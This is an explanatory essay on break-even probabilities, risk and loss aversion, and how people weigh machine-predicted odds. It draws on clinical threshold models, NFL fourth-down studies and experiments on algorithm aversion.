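# Human risk aversion and trust in machine-predicted odds of success

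## What does a predicted chance of success tell someone who must decide?

A decision aid is a statistical formula, a machine-learning model or a language model whose output informs a person's decision. Such aids estimate the chance that a transplanted organ will work, that a patient will survive an operation, that a released prisoner will stay out of trouble, or that a football team will gain the yards it needs. The predicted success probability is the chance the aid gives that a particular action will reach its goal. The person responsible can usually set aside the aid's recommendation, which is called a departure. In an override, someone lets the prediction settle the matter despite that person's refusal. Whether an override is ever a good idea depends partly on what the probability means, and two people who trust it completely can still have good reason to act differently on it.

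Suppose an action gains 100 if it succeeds and loses 60 if it fails, while declining to act gains and loses nothing. The aid predicts a 50% chance of success.

Over many such cases, acting brings in 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 60 = 20 per case, and declining brings in nothing. Someone who ranks options by their average payoff alone is risk-neutral, and a risk-neutral person should act. She should also act at somewhat worse odds. To find out how much worse, call the chance of success p and make acting exactly as good as declining:

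p × (value of success) + (1 − p) × (value of failure) = value of declining

Solving for p gives the break-even probability:

p* = (value of declining − value of failure) / (value of success − value of failure)

With the numbers above that is 60/160, or 37.5%. The aid's 50% is comfortably higher, so she goes ahead.

Now take someone who gives a loss twice the weight of a gain of the same size. Failure counts as −120 for him, and his break-even probability is 120/220, about 54.5%. At 50% the action is worth 50 − 60 = −10 to him, and he declines. He has made no mistake in arithmetic and he doesn't doubt the aid. He and the risk-neutral person disagree about how bad failure would be, and no amount of data on success rates will resolve that. (At a predicted 50%, the dividing line is a loss weight of 100/60, or about 1.67. Anyone who weighs losses more heavily than that should decline.)

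The value of declining matters just as much, though the example sets it at zero. A patient who refuses an operation may get worse. If declining means a loss of 20, the risk-neutral break-even falls to 40/160, or 25%. The person who counts losses double also doubles this one, so his break-even falls to 80/220, about 36%, and he should now act at a 50% chance of success.

Doctors have used a version of this formula for decades. The physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer asked how probable a disease must be before treatment makes sense. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, restate their answer as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating someone who doesn't. If B is 100 and H is 60, the threshold is again 37.5%. Doctors can often run a test before deciding, so Pauker and Kassirer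 (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, derived two thresholds, one between withholding treatment and testing, and another between testing and treating without a test.

The formula has not been popular in clinical practice. According to Djulbegovic and colleagues, its thresholds have looked implausibly far from the ones doctors act on. One explanation is that people break the rules of expected utility, the theory that ranks options by the probability-weighted value of their outcomes. Another is that the original model left out what the patient cares about. Their revision multiplies the harms of treatment by a personal weight. For example, blood thinners prevent clots but cause bleeding. If a patient minds bleeding twice as much as her neighbour does, her risk of a new clot must be twice as high before staying on the drug is worthwhile. A decision that departs from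 the textbook threshold is therefore weak evidence of error until someone has asked how much the patient minds the harms.

### Reasons for caution

"Caution" covers several different attitudes, and they respond to different remedies.

Risk aversion means preferring a safer option to a gamble with an equal or higher average payoff. A risk-averse person might take a sure 15 over the gamble in the example, which is worth 20 on average. Economists usually model this by assuming that each extra unit of wealth matters a little less than the one before. If the value of wealth is its square root, for instance, a person who owns 1,000 has a break-even probability of about 38%, almost the same as a risk-neutral person's. A person with the same attitude who owns only 70 would have 10 left after a failure, and her break-even probability is about 53%. The aid's prediction of 50% is therefore high enough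 only for the richer person to take the gamble.

Loss aversion means giving a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. The man who turned down the even chance of gaining 100 or losing 60 is loss-averse. His attitude depends on the point from which he measures gains and losses. If he is given 60 in advance, he chooses between keeping it and taking an even chance of 160 or nothing. If he sees all these outcomes as gains, his break-even chance of success returns to 37.5%.

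Ambiguity aversion is a dislike of options whose probabilities are unknown or doubted. The standard example is someone who will bet on drawing red from an urn of 50 red and 50 black balls, but not from an urn of 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix. An aid's prediction of a 50% chance can feel like the unknown mix if nobody has checked the aid's record on similar cases. Better evidence about the aid might change an ambiguity-averse person's mind, but it wouldn't change the mind of the loss-averse man, who already believes the number.

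### What makes the number worth using

Two properties of an aid bear on whether its numbers deserve belief.

An aid is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that 70% of the cases it puts at 70% succeed. Comparing a stated probability with a break-even probability only makes sense if the aid is at least roughly calibrated. If only 35% of the cases marked 50% succeed, acting loses 4 on average, and even a risk-neutral person should not act.

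Discrimination is an aid's ability to give higher probabilities to the cases that succeed than to those that fail. An aid can be well calibrated without discriminating well, and vice versa. If half of all cases succeed and an aid gives every case a 50% chance, it is perfectly calibrated but does not discriminate at all. A risk-neutral person would act every time and average 20 per case, the same as if she knew only the overall success rate. With perfect discrimination, she could act only on the successes and average 50 across all cases. An aid that gives 90% to every success and 80% to every failure discriminates perfectly but is poorly calibrated, and anyone who compares its 80% with a break-even of 37.5% will act on every failure.

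Some people object to applying any such number to an individual. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, quotes the psychologist Gordon Allport, who in 1942 considered a delinquent from a broken home. Allport argued that even if 80% of such delinquents reoffend, it did not follow that this one had an 80% chance of reoffending. In his view, the delinquent was either certain to reoffend or certain not to, and anyone who knew all the causes in his life could tell which. The epidemiologist Bradford Hill had a good reply to this sort of argument. If every patient is unique, then a doctor's experience of earlier patients is no guide either, so the objection applies to clinical judgment as well as to statistics.

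Allport was right that the figure describes a group. But the person deciding doesn't know all the causes, so the group's rate is the sensible place to start until she learns something relevant that the aid lacks. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the example of a Professor Glotz, who goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays but has just broken his leg. Anyone who knows about the leg should drop the 90%. People can therefore have good reasons to depart from a prediction that have nothing to do with their attitudes to risk. Meehl added, though, that people who claim to spot such exceptions should have their guesses counted and scored like everyone else's.

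In studies comparing the two, statistical formulas have usually predicted outcomes at least as well as experts. Grove and Meehl's *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (1996) traces the first comparison to 1928, when the sociologist Ernest Burgess scored 3,000 Illinois parolees by adding up favourable factors from a list of 21. Three prison psychiatrists were slightly better than his tally at predicting success on parole and much worse at predicting failure. Meehl's 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* gathered about 20 such studies, and by Grove and Meehl's count the statistical method equalled or beat the expert in every one. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Robyn Dawes argued that even formulas with crudely chosen weights outperform clinical intuition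 when the task is to predict one number from others. Dawes, David Faust and Meehl reviewed the general case in *Science* in 1989. Of the 136 studies in a later count by Grove and Meehl, 64 favoured the formula, 64 were roughly even and 8 favoured the expert, although the expert had more information than the formula in most of them.

Recht thinks the comparisons were set up in a way that favored formulas over experts. Suppose past cases are sorted into groups with identical recorded data, and all predictions are scored by their average accuracy. The best prediction for each group then depends only on how often its members had the outcome in question. A formula built from past rates will come close to that, provided the future resembles the past, and an expert limited to the same data can at most match the best such formula. This seems right, but the result still matters, because a hospital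 that treats thousands of patients has good reason to care about averages. The argument does limit the finding to questions with a short list of possible answers and data that a machine can read. The finding is also only about prediction, so an expert could lose all 136 comparisons and still be right to decline a 50% chance in the running example, if failure is bad enough for the person who would bear it.

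### Choosing a gamble and choosing an adviser

So far the choice has been between a gamble and a safe option. Researchers who study mistrust of machines often look at a different choice, in which someone must follow one of two advisers and has no safe option.

In *Algorithm aversion depending on the consequences of a decision*, Filiz, Kirchhoff and colleagues (2026) asked students to base a business decision on the advice of either an experienced management consultant, whose advice succeeds in 60 cases out of 100, or a computer program, whose advice succeeds in 70. Students earned €1 for a success and nothing for a failure, whichever adviser they chose.

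Filiz and colleagues argue for the program from expected value: 70 cents against 60. That undersells it. Risk-averse people don't rank options by average payoff, so one of them might think the argument doesn't apply to her. It does. Write u(1) for the value she places on having the euro and u(0) for the value of going without. An adviser with success rate q is then worth

u(0) + q × [u(1) − u(0)]

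Raising the chance of winning the euro from 60% to 70% adds 0.10 × [u(1) − u(0)] to expected utility. Risk aversion or loss aversion can change the size of the difference in brackets, but it stays positive for anyone who would rather have the euro than not, so the program is better at every level of risk aversion.

The same conclusion follows without any theory of utility. Suppose one ball is drawn from an urn of 100 numbered balls, and the consultant's advice succeeds on balls 1 to 60 and the program's on balls 1 to 70. The program's advice succeeds on every ball where the consultant's does, and on ten more. Economists call this stochastic dominance. Higher stakes strengthen the case for the program. The worse a failure would be, the more those ten extra balls matter, so a cautious person has more reason than a reckless one to want the better adviser.

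Some people choose a human judge over an algorithm despite evidence that the algorithm performs better. Sunstein and Gaffe (2024), in *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, say that in such cases this choice, known as algorithm aversion, appears to be a serious mistake. They are right to hedge, because the dominance argument holds only if the chooser believes the two success rates and cares only about the outcome. Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, similarly divides the possible sources of the aversion into beliefs about ability and a plain dislike of selecting an algorithm. Someone who suspects that the 70% came from easier cases doesn't accept that it can be compared directly with the 60%. People can also care about more than results. Sunstein and Gaffe mention a retiree who picks his own investments, knowing that he will probably earn less, because he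 wants the choice to be his. That motive cannot explain a preference for the consultant, since the student hands over the decision either way, but a moral conviction that humans should make certain decisions could.

The two advisers must also offer the same prizes, and outside the laboratory they often don't, because they make different kinds of mistakes. In the earlier example, a success gains 100 and a failure loses 60. If 50 of 100 cases would succeed, a bold adviser might recommend acting on all 50 successes and 30 of the failures, which makes it right 70 times. A timid adviser that recommends acting on only 10 of the successes and none of the failures is right 60 times. Following the bold adviser earns 5,000 − 1,800 = 3,200, and following the timid one earns 1,000. Doubling the losses cuts the bold adviser's total to 1,400, which is still higher. But someone who gives losses three times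 the weight of gains gets −400 from the bold adviser, and should follow the timid one despite its lower success rate. When one adviser errs by acting and the other by holding back, choosing between them is partly a choice between a gamble and a safe option, so the person's own break-even probability matters again.

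## Do people turn down gambles that the odds favour?

To show that people turn down good gambles, a researcher has to know what those people want. Someone who refuses an even chance of gaining 100 or losing 60 may just hate losing, and an outsider can't call that a mistake. Professional American football avoids much of this difficulty, because winning is nearly the only goal and almost every game ends in a win or a loss. Coaches should therefore pick the option with the higher chance of winning, however much they dread losing. The same reasoning applies to the two advisers in the student experiment.

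### The choice on fourth down

The team with the ball tries to run or throw it towards the opponent's goal line, on a field 100 yards long. It has four plays, called downs, to gain ten yards. If it does, it earns a "first down", which gives it four more plays. Getting the ball over the goal line is a touchdown, worth six points plus a kick that almost always adds a seventh.

A team that still needs yards after three plays can punt, which means kicking the ball away so that the opponent starts further back. If it is close enough, it can instead try to kick the ball between two posts for a field goal, worth three points. It can also "go for it" and use the last play to try to gain the missing yards. The team keeps the ball or scores if this works, but otherwise the opponent takes over where the play ended. "Fourth and 2" means that the team needs two yards, and "fourth and goal" means that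 going for it succeeds only if the team scores a touchdown.

Going for it is the gamble, and kicking is the safer option. The head coach usually chooses between them in a few seconds.

### Romer's estimates

In *Do Firms Maximize?*, the economist David Romer (2005) used records of 732 National Football League (NFL) games from the 1998 to 2000 seasons to work out which choice was better. He concentrated on the first quarter of each game, when neither the clock nor a lopsided score has much effect on tactics.

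He first needed a value for having the ball at each point on the field. He defined it as the number of points by which the team with the ball will, on average, go on to outscore an equally good opponent. Each value depends on the others:

V(now) = average of [points scored before the next situation ± V(next situation)]

The sign is positive if the team still has the ball in the next situation and negative if the opponent has it. Romer estimated the values of 101 situations together, so that they were consistent with one another. He estimated that a first down on a team's own 1-yard line is worth −1.6 points, because the opponent is more likely to score next. The value reaches zero around the team's own 15-yard line and then rises by a point roughly every 18 yards. A field goal is worth 2.4 points rather than 3, and a touchdown 6.4 rather than 7, because the scoring team must then kick the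 ball to its opponent.

Romer estimated the value of kicks from what happened after real ones. Coaches went for it on fourth down too rarely for him to do the same with those attempts, so he used third-down plays instead. Away from the goal line, these plays succeeded 64% of the time with one yard to go, 44% with five and 34% with ten.

By his figures, a team in its own half should go for it with less than about four yards to go. The limit rises to 9.8 yards at the opponent's 33-yard line, where a field goal often misses and a punt gains little ground. It drops to four yards at the opponent's 21, and a team within five yards of the goal line should always go for it.

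Football coaches usually turned down gambles that the odds favoured. On the 1,068 fourth downs where Romer's analysis favoured going for it, they kicked 959 times. On the 1,604 where it favoured kicking, they went for it 9 times. Romer made his calculations afterwards, so the coaches were relying on their own judgment rather than rejecting advice.

Take fourth and goal on the 2-yard line. A field goal is almost certain and worth 2.4. A touchdown is worth 6.4. Failure isn't so bad, because it leaves the opponent pinned against its own goal line, and Romer's estimates imply that this is worth about 1.5 points to the team that failed. The break-even probability is therefore

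p* = (2.4 − 1.5) / (6.4 − 1.5) ≈ 18%

The actual chance of a touchdown was about 45%. Teams faced this choice nine times in the sample and kicked all nine times. Romer gives similar figures for two other plays:

| Situation | Break-even probability | Actual chance of success | Rise in chance of winning from going for it | What teams did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth and goal on the 2 | 18% | about 45% | about 3 percentage points | always kicked |
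| Fourth and goal on the 1 | 16% | 62% | about 5 percentage points | kicked about half the time |
| Fourth and 1, between the opponent's 35 and 40 | 39% | 64% | about 2.5 percentage points | kicked about half the time |

### Could the coaches have been right?

Romer measured points, but coaches want to win games, and a sure three points might be better than a three-in-seven chance of seven if the first few points matter most. To check, Romer combined the half-time scores of pairs of games with similar favourites into about 26,700 artificial final scores, and calculated how often a few extra points would have changed the winner. Three more points raised the chance of winning by 6.8 percentage points, and seven by 16.2. Seven points were therefore worth 2.4 times as much as three, slightly more than the ratio of seven to three, so being cautious about points doesn't help a team win.

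Kicking on fourth down is even harder to defend when a team is behind and needs large changes in the score. Romer looked at later parts of games in which the team with the ball trailed by at least four points but still had a realistic chance of winning. His first-quarter analysis favoured going for it 1,147 times in these situations, and teams did so 596 times.

Coaches also know things that Romer's averages leave out, such as the wind or the state of their own players, which could sometimes justify a kick. But in their own half of the field, coaches went for it on only 7 of the 512 plays where his figures favoured it, and exceptional circumstances can't explain the other 505. If coaches had been choosing only the rare good opportunities, their attempts should also have turned out much better than average. Romer compared 1,338 real fourth-down attempts with his predictions from third downs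 and found almost no difference.

Some coaches worry that a failed fourth-down attempt demoralises the team. Romer examined what followed 636 very bad plays, including failed fourth downs and lost balls, and found no sign that teams did worse afterwards than expected from their field position.

A coach might still turn down a favourable gamble because he cares about his chance of winning as it changes during the game and hates to see it fall. On fourth and 1 near the opponent's 38, a punt leaves a team with about a 51% chance of winning. Going for it raises that to 57% if it works and cuts it to 47% if it doesn't, for an average of 53.3%. To prefer the punt, a coach must weigh falls roughly three times as heavily as rises, which is a lot for a probability that stops mattering when the game ends.

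### The price of kicking

Romer roughly estimated that better fourth-down decisions would raise a team's chance of winning a game by about 2.1 percentage points. Over a 16-game season, that is slightly more than one extra win every three years. He found it striking that coaches kept making this mistake in a market where they earned about $3 million a year and more than a fifth of them changed jobs annually. The small gain may partly explain why the mistake lasted, since an owner would struggle to notice a third of a win in a season's results.

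The gain from going for it on fourth down is hard to estimate from real games, because teams that go for it are often losing, and losing teams tend to be weaker. Yam and Lopez (2019), in *What was lost?*, tried to account for this by comparing similar cases. They took the 13,172 fourth downs from the 2004 to 2016 seasons on which the New York Times' "4th Down Bot", a public decision aid, favoured going for it. Teams kicked on 71% of them.

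Yam and Lopez then paired kicks with plays on which another team had gone for it. The plays in each pair had the same number of yards to go and a similar time in the game, starting chance of winning and propensity score. The propensity score is the estimated probability that a team would go for it, given the score, the weather, the strength of both sides and other recorded facts. In one pair, Atlanta punted on fourth and 2 in a tied game in 2013, and its chance of winning fell by 2.4 percentage points. New England went for it in nearly the same position in 2005, gained four yards and saw its chance rise by 8.5 points, a difference of 10.9 points in favour of going for it. In other pairs, the attempt failed and the comparison favoured kicking.

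Across 7,698 pairs, going for it was better than kicking by 1.9 percentage points on average. That equals 4.7 wins per team over 13 seasons, or about 0.4 a year, which is close to Romer's figure despite the quite different method. The estimate was clearly above zero for 29 of the 32 teams. The largest missed gains came with two yards to go, but attempts did slightly worse than kicks with more than four yards to go.

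Matching can only account for recorded differences. If coaches go for it when they spot a tired defender, the attempts in these pairs had better prospects than the kicks, and 0.4 is too high. The figure also assumes that only one team changes its strategy. But the Bot's simple chart left out the score and the clock, so a better aid should have yielded more wins.

### Inferring a coach's attitude to risk

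In *Learning Risk Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, Sandholtz, Wu and colleagues (2023) inferred coaches' attitudes to risk from their decisions, assuming that those decisions were right by the coaches' own standards.

They measure a coach's attitude to risk as a quantile, with a lower quantile meaning more caution. Imagine 100 possible results of each option, sorted from worst to best. A coach at quantile 0.3 compares the 30th result on each list and chooses the option where it is better. If an attempt would succeed 60 times in 100, the 30th result is a failure, so this coach punts. The 50th result is a success, so a coach at quantile 0.5 makes the attempt.

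Sandholtz and colleagues used plays from 2014 to 2022 to find the quantiles whose recommendations disagreed least often with coaches' decisions. They fitted quantiles the same way to the recommendations of a model that maximises the chance of winning. The coaches' quantiles were lower in almost every situation, meaning that their choices were more cautious than the model's. By the central estimates, no coach took more risk in his own half than a policy of maximising average points would. Coaches took more risk in the opponent's half, and their tolerance for risk rose over the years. Coaches with higher tolerance also gained more points on fourth down, after allowing for team strength, though tolerance accounted for only about 5% of the variation.

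The method treats every decision as correct, so it counts mistakes as preferences. A coach who wrongly thinks an attempt will probably fail looks the same as one who knows the odds and dislikes the gamble. Some of the difference between the two halves of the field probably comes from the data, because the win-maximising model's choices also appeared bolder in the opponent's half, even though it maximises wins everywhere.

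The models used to judge coaches may favour going for it too often. Sandholtz and colleagues cite Daly-Grafstein's finding that good teams go for it more often than bad ones, which makes attempts look safer than they would be for teams in general. The overall conclusion seems to survive such corrections, since *Analytics, have some humility* (Brill, Yurko and Wyner, 2023) still found coaches too conservative after allowing for the uncertainty in win-probability models.

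### Misjudgment, dislike of losing, or fear of the sack

Yam and Lopez mention loss aversion as a popular explanation for kicking, and quote the baseball manager Sparky Anderson's remark that losing hurts twice as much as winning feels good. But a coach who hates losing the game has all the more reason to go for it when that gives the better chance of winning. Loss aversion could explain a punt if the coach fears a smaller, more immediate loss, such as losing the ball in front of a crowd.

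A better explanation is that coaches protect their jobs. People blame the coach when an attempt fails, but they tend to blame the players when a team punts and later loses. Scientific American's *Fact or Fiction* describes a December 2007 game in which the Baltimore Ravens trailed by three points with seconds left, close to the goal line, against a team that had lost all 13 of its games. Their coach, Brian Billick, whom the Ravens fired later that month, chose the field goal that tied the game, and they lost in overtime. Asked why he hadn't gone for the win, he said he could imagine the criticism if the attempt had failed.

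Yam and Lopez cite a study of college football by Owens and Roach, which found that coaches grew more conservative on fourth down as they became more likely to be fired. If fear of being fired drives these decisions, coaches may not be making a mistake, because they are trying to protect their jobs rather than maximise their team's chance of winning.

Romer proposed a way to tell error from preference. If coaches kicked because they or their fans disliked risk, he argued, their behaviour would stay the same. If they wanted to win and misjudged the odds, then data, computers and published analyses would gradually lead them to the better choice.

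Between 2004 and 2016, teams went for it on 12% to 17% of fourth downs, with no clear trend, according to Yam and Lopez. They later began going for it more often. With a week of the 2025 season left, teams had already made a record 837 attempts, according to Fox Sports' *NFL's fourth-down revolution and new rules lead to record-low punts in 2025*. That is about 26 per team in 16 games, compared with Scientific American's 2007 figure of 16.7 for a full 16-game season.

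The football statistics company PFF reports an even steeper rise. Its *Identifying the NFL's most and least aggressive teams on fourth down* gives an average of 30.75 attempts per team in 2025, up from 16.72 ten years earlier. That would make 984 attempts across the league. The other tally stood at 837 with one week left, so teams would have needed nearly three times their usual weekly number to reach 984. PFF probably counts some plays that the other tally leaves out.

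Better offences explain only a small part of the change. Fox Sports reports that on fourth and 1 in the opponent's half, teams went for it 70% of the time in 2014 and 88% in 2024, while their success rate rose from 64% to 72%. But Romer had calculated that around the opponent's 38, a team needs to succeed only 39% of the time to break even on such a play. The odds therefore already strongly favoured going for it in 2014, when teams declined 30% of the time.

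By Romer's test, this is evidence that coaches were making mistakes rather than acting on a fixed dislike of risk. It doesn't rule out fear of being fired, because once commentators and owners know the odds, they may also blame a coach for punting on fourth and 1. A coach who cared only about his job would then go for it more often, even if his own beliefs and attitude to risk hadn't changed.

### Managers and their projects

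Company managers face a similar choice when they approve or reject a risky investment. Romer cites Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo's *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993) as part of the evidence that firms judge risky projects one at a time and avoid them even when a project would hardly change the risk to the firm's total profits.

A company manager can easily face incentives like the coach's. Suppose a project would gain the company 100 if it succeeds and lose it 60 if it fails. The company's break-even probability is then 37.5%. The manager gets a bonus if the project succeeds and loses her job if it fails, and losing the job is three times as bad for her as the bonus is good, so her break-even probability is 75%. If an aid predicts a 60% chance of success, the company should want the project, but she will turn it down even if she fully believes the prediction.

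It is much harder to show that real managers behave this way. Romer notes that large firms' decisions are complicated and data on them are difficult to obtain, which is why he studied football. Nobody has thousands of near-identical investments with the odds worked out for each, so a manager who rejects a project may be doing so because they know its forecast is too optimistic.

### Gambles that people take too readily

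*Beyond the Binder* (2025), a Princeton undergraduate thesis, concludes that college football coaches are too aggressive on fourth down, whereas larger studies of professionals found too much caution. It compares coaches' choices in seasons from 2021 onwards with a machine-learning model's recommendations, and estimates that excessive aggression loses them about a quarter of a game a year. The thesis covers only high-stakes fourth downs and, according to its abstract, needs further validation, so it is weak evidence against the larger studies. Its conclusion is still plausible, because coaches who have absorbed the slogan that they should go for it more often could easily overdo it.

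PFF suspects something similar of two professional teams, the Chicago Bears and Arizona Cardinals. Between 2021 and 2025, both were among the teams that went for it most and among the five whose decisions least often matched PFF's model. The Seattle Seahawks made the fewest attempts of any team, but their decisions matched the model about 80% of the time, the second-highest rate in the league.

Coaches also take more risk when their team is likely to lose. Sandholtz and colleagues found that when a team had less than a 20% chance of winning, about half the coaches took more risk in the opponent's half than would maximise their average points. Much of this is sensible, since a team that is far behind needs something unlikely to happen. Only four coaches took more risk than would maximise their chance of winning, according to the study's model.

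Players in some sports seem to follow roughly the best strategy. Romer mentions studies of tennis serves and soccer penalty kicks that found no large departures from it.

Many people accept bad odds when the prize is big enough, as lottery players do. Romer describes experiments by Selten, Sadrieh and Abbink in which people chose among lotteries that paid out in further lottery tickets. They were very cautious about gambles that, like a fourth down, lacked a small chance of an extreme result. But they often sought risk when playing for tickets in the kinds of gamble where people often seek it for money. So when an aid predicts a 5% chance of a huge gain, its user may be more likely to go wrong by accepting the gamble than by refusing it.

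## Do high stakes make people discount a machine's success rate, and why?

Filiz and colleagues had 150 students choose between a management consultant with a 60% success rate and a computer program with a 70% success rate. They told half the students that the decision would barely change the company's profit. They told the other half that a failure would cut profit dramatically and might put the company out of business. The success rates and the €1 prize were the same in both versions.

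Of the 75 students in each group, 13 (17.3%) chose the consultant when little was at stake, and 23 (30.7%) did when the company's survival was at stake. Only the described consequences differed between the groups, so this is fairly direct evidence that high stakes make people discount a machine's success rate, but it is also rather weak. The p-value is 0.056, so if the stakes had no effect, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in about 6% of such experiments. The true gap could plausibly be anywhere from zero to about 27 percentage points.

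Filiz and colleagues report a clearer result for the 99 business students, who may find such decisions more familiar. Among them, the share choosing the consultant rose from 11.5% when the stakes were low to 36.2% when they were high (p = 0.008). Subtracting these students from the full sample shows that the share fell among the other 51, mostly automotive engineers, from 7 of 23 (30%) to 6 of 28 (21%). It is hard to see why a threat to a company would push business students towards the consultant and engineers away from him. Results from small groups are noisy, so the result for all 150 is probably the one to rely on.

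The stakes were also imaginary, since no company existed and choosing the consultant cost a student 10 cents on average in either version. Filiz and colleagues kept the prize equal because each student saw only one version and wouldn't have known if the other group was playing for more. This isn't a very good reason, since someone playing for €100 will care about it whether or not she knows that others are playing for €1. Most students chose the better adviser anyway. Even when the company's survival was at stake, 69% chose the program.

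### Two more experiments from the same laboratory

An earlier experiment found a larger gap. Filiz, Judek and colleagues (2021), in *The Tragedy of Algorithm Aversion*, asked 143 students to imagine running a business that offers a service, which either human experts or an algorithm could perform. Again, the humans succeeded 60% of the time and the algorithm 70%. Each student considered one of six services. Three could do serious harm if they went wrong: driving passengers, reading MRI scans and assessing criminal case files. The other three were dating, choosing recipes for cooking boxes and forecasting the weather. Of the students given a lower-stakes service, 29% chose the humans, compared with 49% of those given a higher-stakes one (p = 0.014).

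The two groups differed in more than the gravity of the consequences, although the working paper describes that as the only difference. A driverless car and a recipe picker also differ in how hard their tasks are, how familiar they are and how much people have read about their failures. Ibrahim Filiz and Markus Spiwoks, who worked on both studies, concede in the 2026 paper that this was a major weakness of the earlier one, which was published in 2023 as *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity*. They tried to fix it with the consultant experiment.

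Bizer, Filiz and colleagues (2024), in *Casting out the devil with Beelzebub?*, put the students' own money at risk. All 200 first completed 50 rounds of a tedious coding task. Half received a €5 note and then chose between a robo-adviser (an automated investment program) and a human expert for an investment that could lose them €3. The chance of loss was 30% with the robo-adviser and 40% with the expert. The other half received €2 and could gain €3, with a 70% chance through the robo-adviser and 60% through the expert. Everyone ended up with either €5 or €2, and with either adviser, the chances of each were the same in both groups. Yet 23% chose the human when they stood to lose money, compared with only 9% when they stood to gain it (p = 0.007).

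| Experiment | Chose the human, milder version | Chose the human, graver version | Average cost of choosing the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six services, 143 students | 29% | 49% | 40 cents |
| Consultant or program, 150 students | 17% | 31% | 10 cents |
| Own money lost or gained, 200 students | 9% | 23% | 30 cents |

All three gaps are in the same direction, so chance is less likely to explain them all. But they come from one laboratory, at Ostfalia University in Wolfsburg, which ran the second and third experiments in the same fortnight of 2024. None of the experiments gave students a choice between two human advisers with success rates of 60% and 70%. Without that comparison, it is unclear how many students would have picked the worse adviser out of carelessness even if both were human.

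### When people can also use their own judgment

Other researchers have raised the stakes and found quite different results. In their experiments, people judge a case themselves with the help of an AI system's answer, so those who depart from its advice are trusting themselves rather than another adviser.

Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, asked 302 people to tell real hotel reviews from fake ones, a task at which people do little better than chance. Participants answered, saw the AI's answer and could then change their own. A correct final answer earned 50 cents, and in some rounds a wrong one also cost 80 cents. The threat of losing money had mixed effects on how well people used the advice, though Haduong and Smith had expected it to help. People who stood to lose money corrected more of their own mistakes by following the AI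 when its answer came with key words in the review highlighted, but fewer when it came with a written explanation. With no explanation at all, the threat hardly changed how many mistakes people corrected, but they more often gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one. They also took 40% longer to make their first judgment, with very little gain in accuracy.

Johnson (2026), in *Raising the Stakes*, found that higher stakes made people defer to a machine too much. His 52 participants diagnosed an invented bone disease from X-rays of block-shaped creatures, with help from an AI whose suggestions were right for 28 of the 40 images. He told one group that the disease was mild and that a £1.50 bonus would shrink if their accuracy fell below 75%. He told the other that the disease was life-threatening, that treatment was invasive, and that a £4.50 bonus would shrink if their accuracy fell below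 90%. The second group deliberated longer, accepted more of the AI's wrong suggestions and was no more accurate. Johnson suspects that people who can't verify their own judgment may defer to the AI under pressure. However, the study is small, and the typical participant in both groups gave the task the top score for importance, so describing the disease as life-threatening may have added little to the effect of the money.

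People sometimes prefer algorithms even when little is at stake. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that members of the public followed advice more closely when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than from other people. The preference was weaker when the alternative was their own estimate, and weaker among experts. Logg and colleagues point out that researchers had assumed for decades, largely from anecdotes, that people distrust algorithms. The tasks included guessing people's weight and forecasting song rankings, according to *Beware the performance of an algorithm before relying on it*. The same paper reports that Logg and colleagues suspect some supposed algorithm aversion is just a reluctance to take anybody's advice. That reluctance can't explain why students chose the consultant, since both options were advisers.

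The label can also have the opposite effect. *Blame the Machine?*, a study of personnel decisions, describes an experiment in which 130 graduate business students discounted the same stock-price forecast more steeply when they thought an algorithm had made it than when they thought a person had.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments tested different situations. The Wolfsburg students knew both success rates, saw no forecasts and chose an adviser once. Logg's participants saw a label but no success rate. Haduong and Smith's participants could inspect every case, so higher stakes gave them a reason to look more closely, which could make them trust their own judgment more or less. None of these experiments had people choose between a human and a machine with known success rates while varying how much real money was at stake. Bizer and colleagues came closest,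 but they varied how the money was described, not the amount.

### Risk aversion and loss aversion

Risk aversion doesn't explain the consultant's extra supporters, because the program is the better choice at every level of risk aversion, and higher stakes strengthen the case for it.

Risk-averse people might still dislike machines for some other reason. A researcher could check by measuring attitudes to risk separately and seeing whether they predict who chooses the human. Haduong and Smith did something close to this. They measured risk aversion with a personality questionnaire, which included statements such as "I avoid dangerous situations", and with a series of choices between safer and riskier lotteries. People who scored as more risk-averse on either measure were less likely to replace their own wrong answer with the AI's right one.

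This is the best evidence that risk aversion plays a role, but it has several problems. The questionnaire classed 65% of participants as risk-loving, while the lotteries classed 70% as risk-averse, so it isn't clear what trait the researchers measured. If risk-averse people simply discounted the AI, they should also have been better at resisting its wrong answers, but they weren't. Participants also didn't know how often the AI was right, so they may have been reacting to unknown odds rather than to risk. A representative survey, *People underestimate the errors made by algorithms*, found no relationship between people's risk preferences and the errors they would accept from an algorithm in three areas of life.

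Loss aversion is an even worse explanation, because it predicts the opposite of what happened. Bizer and colleagues cite a review of 607 estimates in which a loss weighs, on average, about twice as much as an equal gain. In their experiment, the robo-adviser improved the student's chances by ten percentage points. For a student who could gain €3, that was worth 0.10 × €3 = 30 cents. For one who could lose €3 and felt it as €6, it was worth 0.10 × €6 = 60 cents. Loss aversion should have made the robo-adviser twice as attractive to students who faced a loss. Bizer and colleagues predicted that more people would choose it, but its share fell from 91% to 77%.

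They explain this by saying that a loss feels more serious than a missed gain, and that people avoid algorithms in serious matters. This may be true, but it only restates the pattern that needs explaining. They also cite an experiment by Lin and colleagues in which people's trust in a computer's advice did not depend on whether gains or losses were involved.

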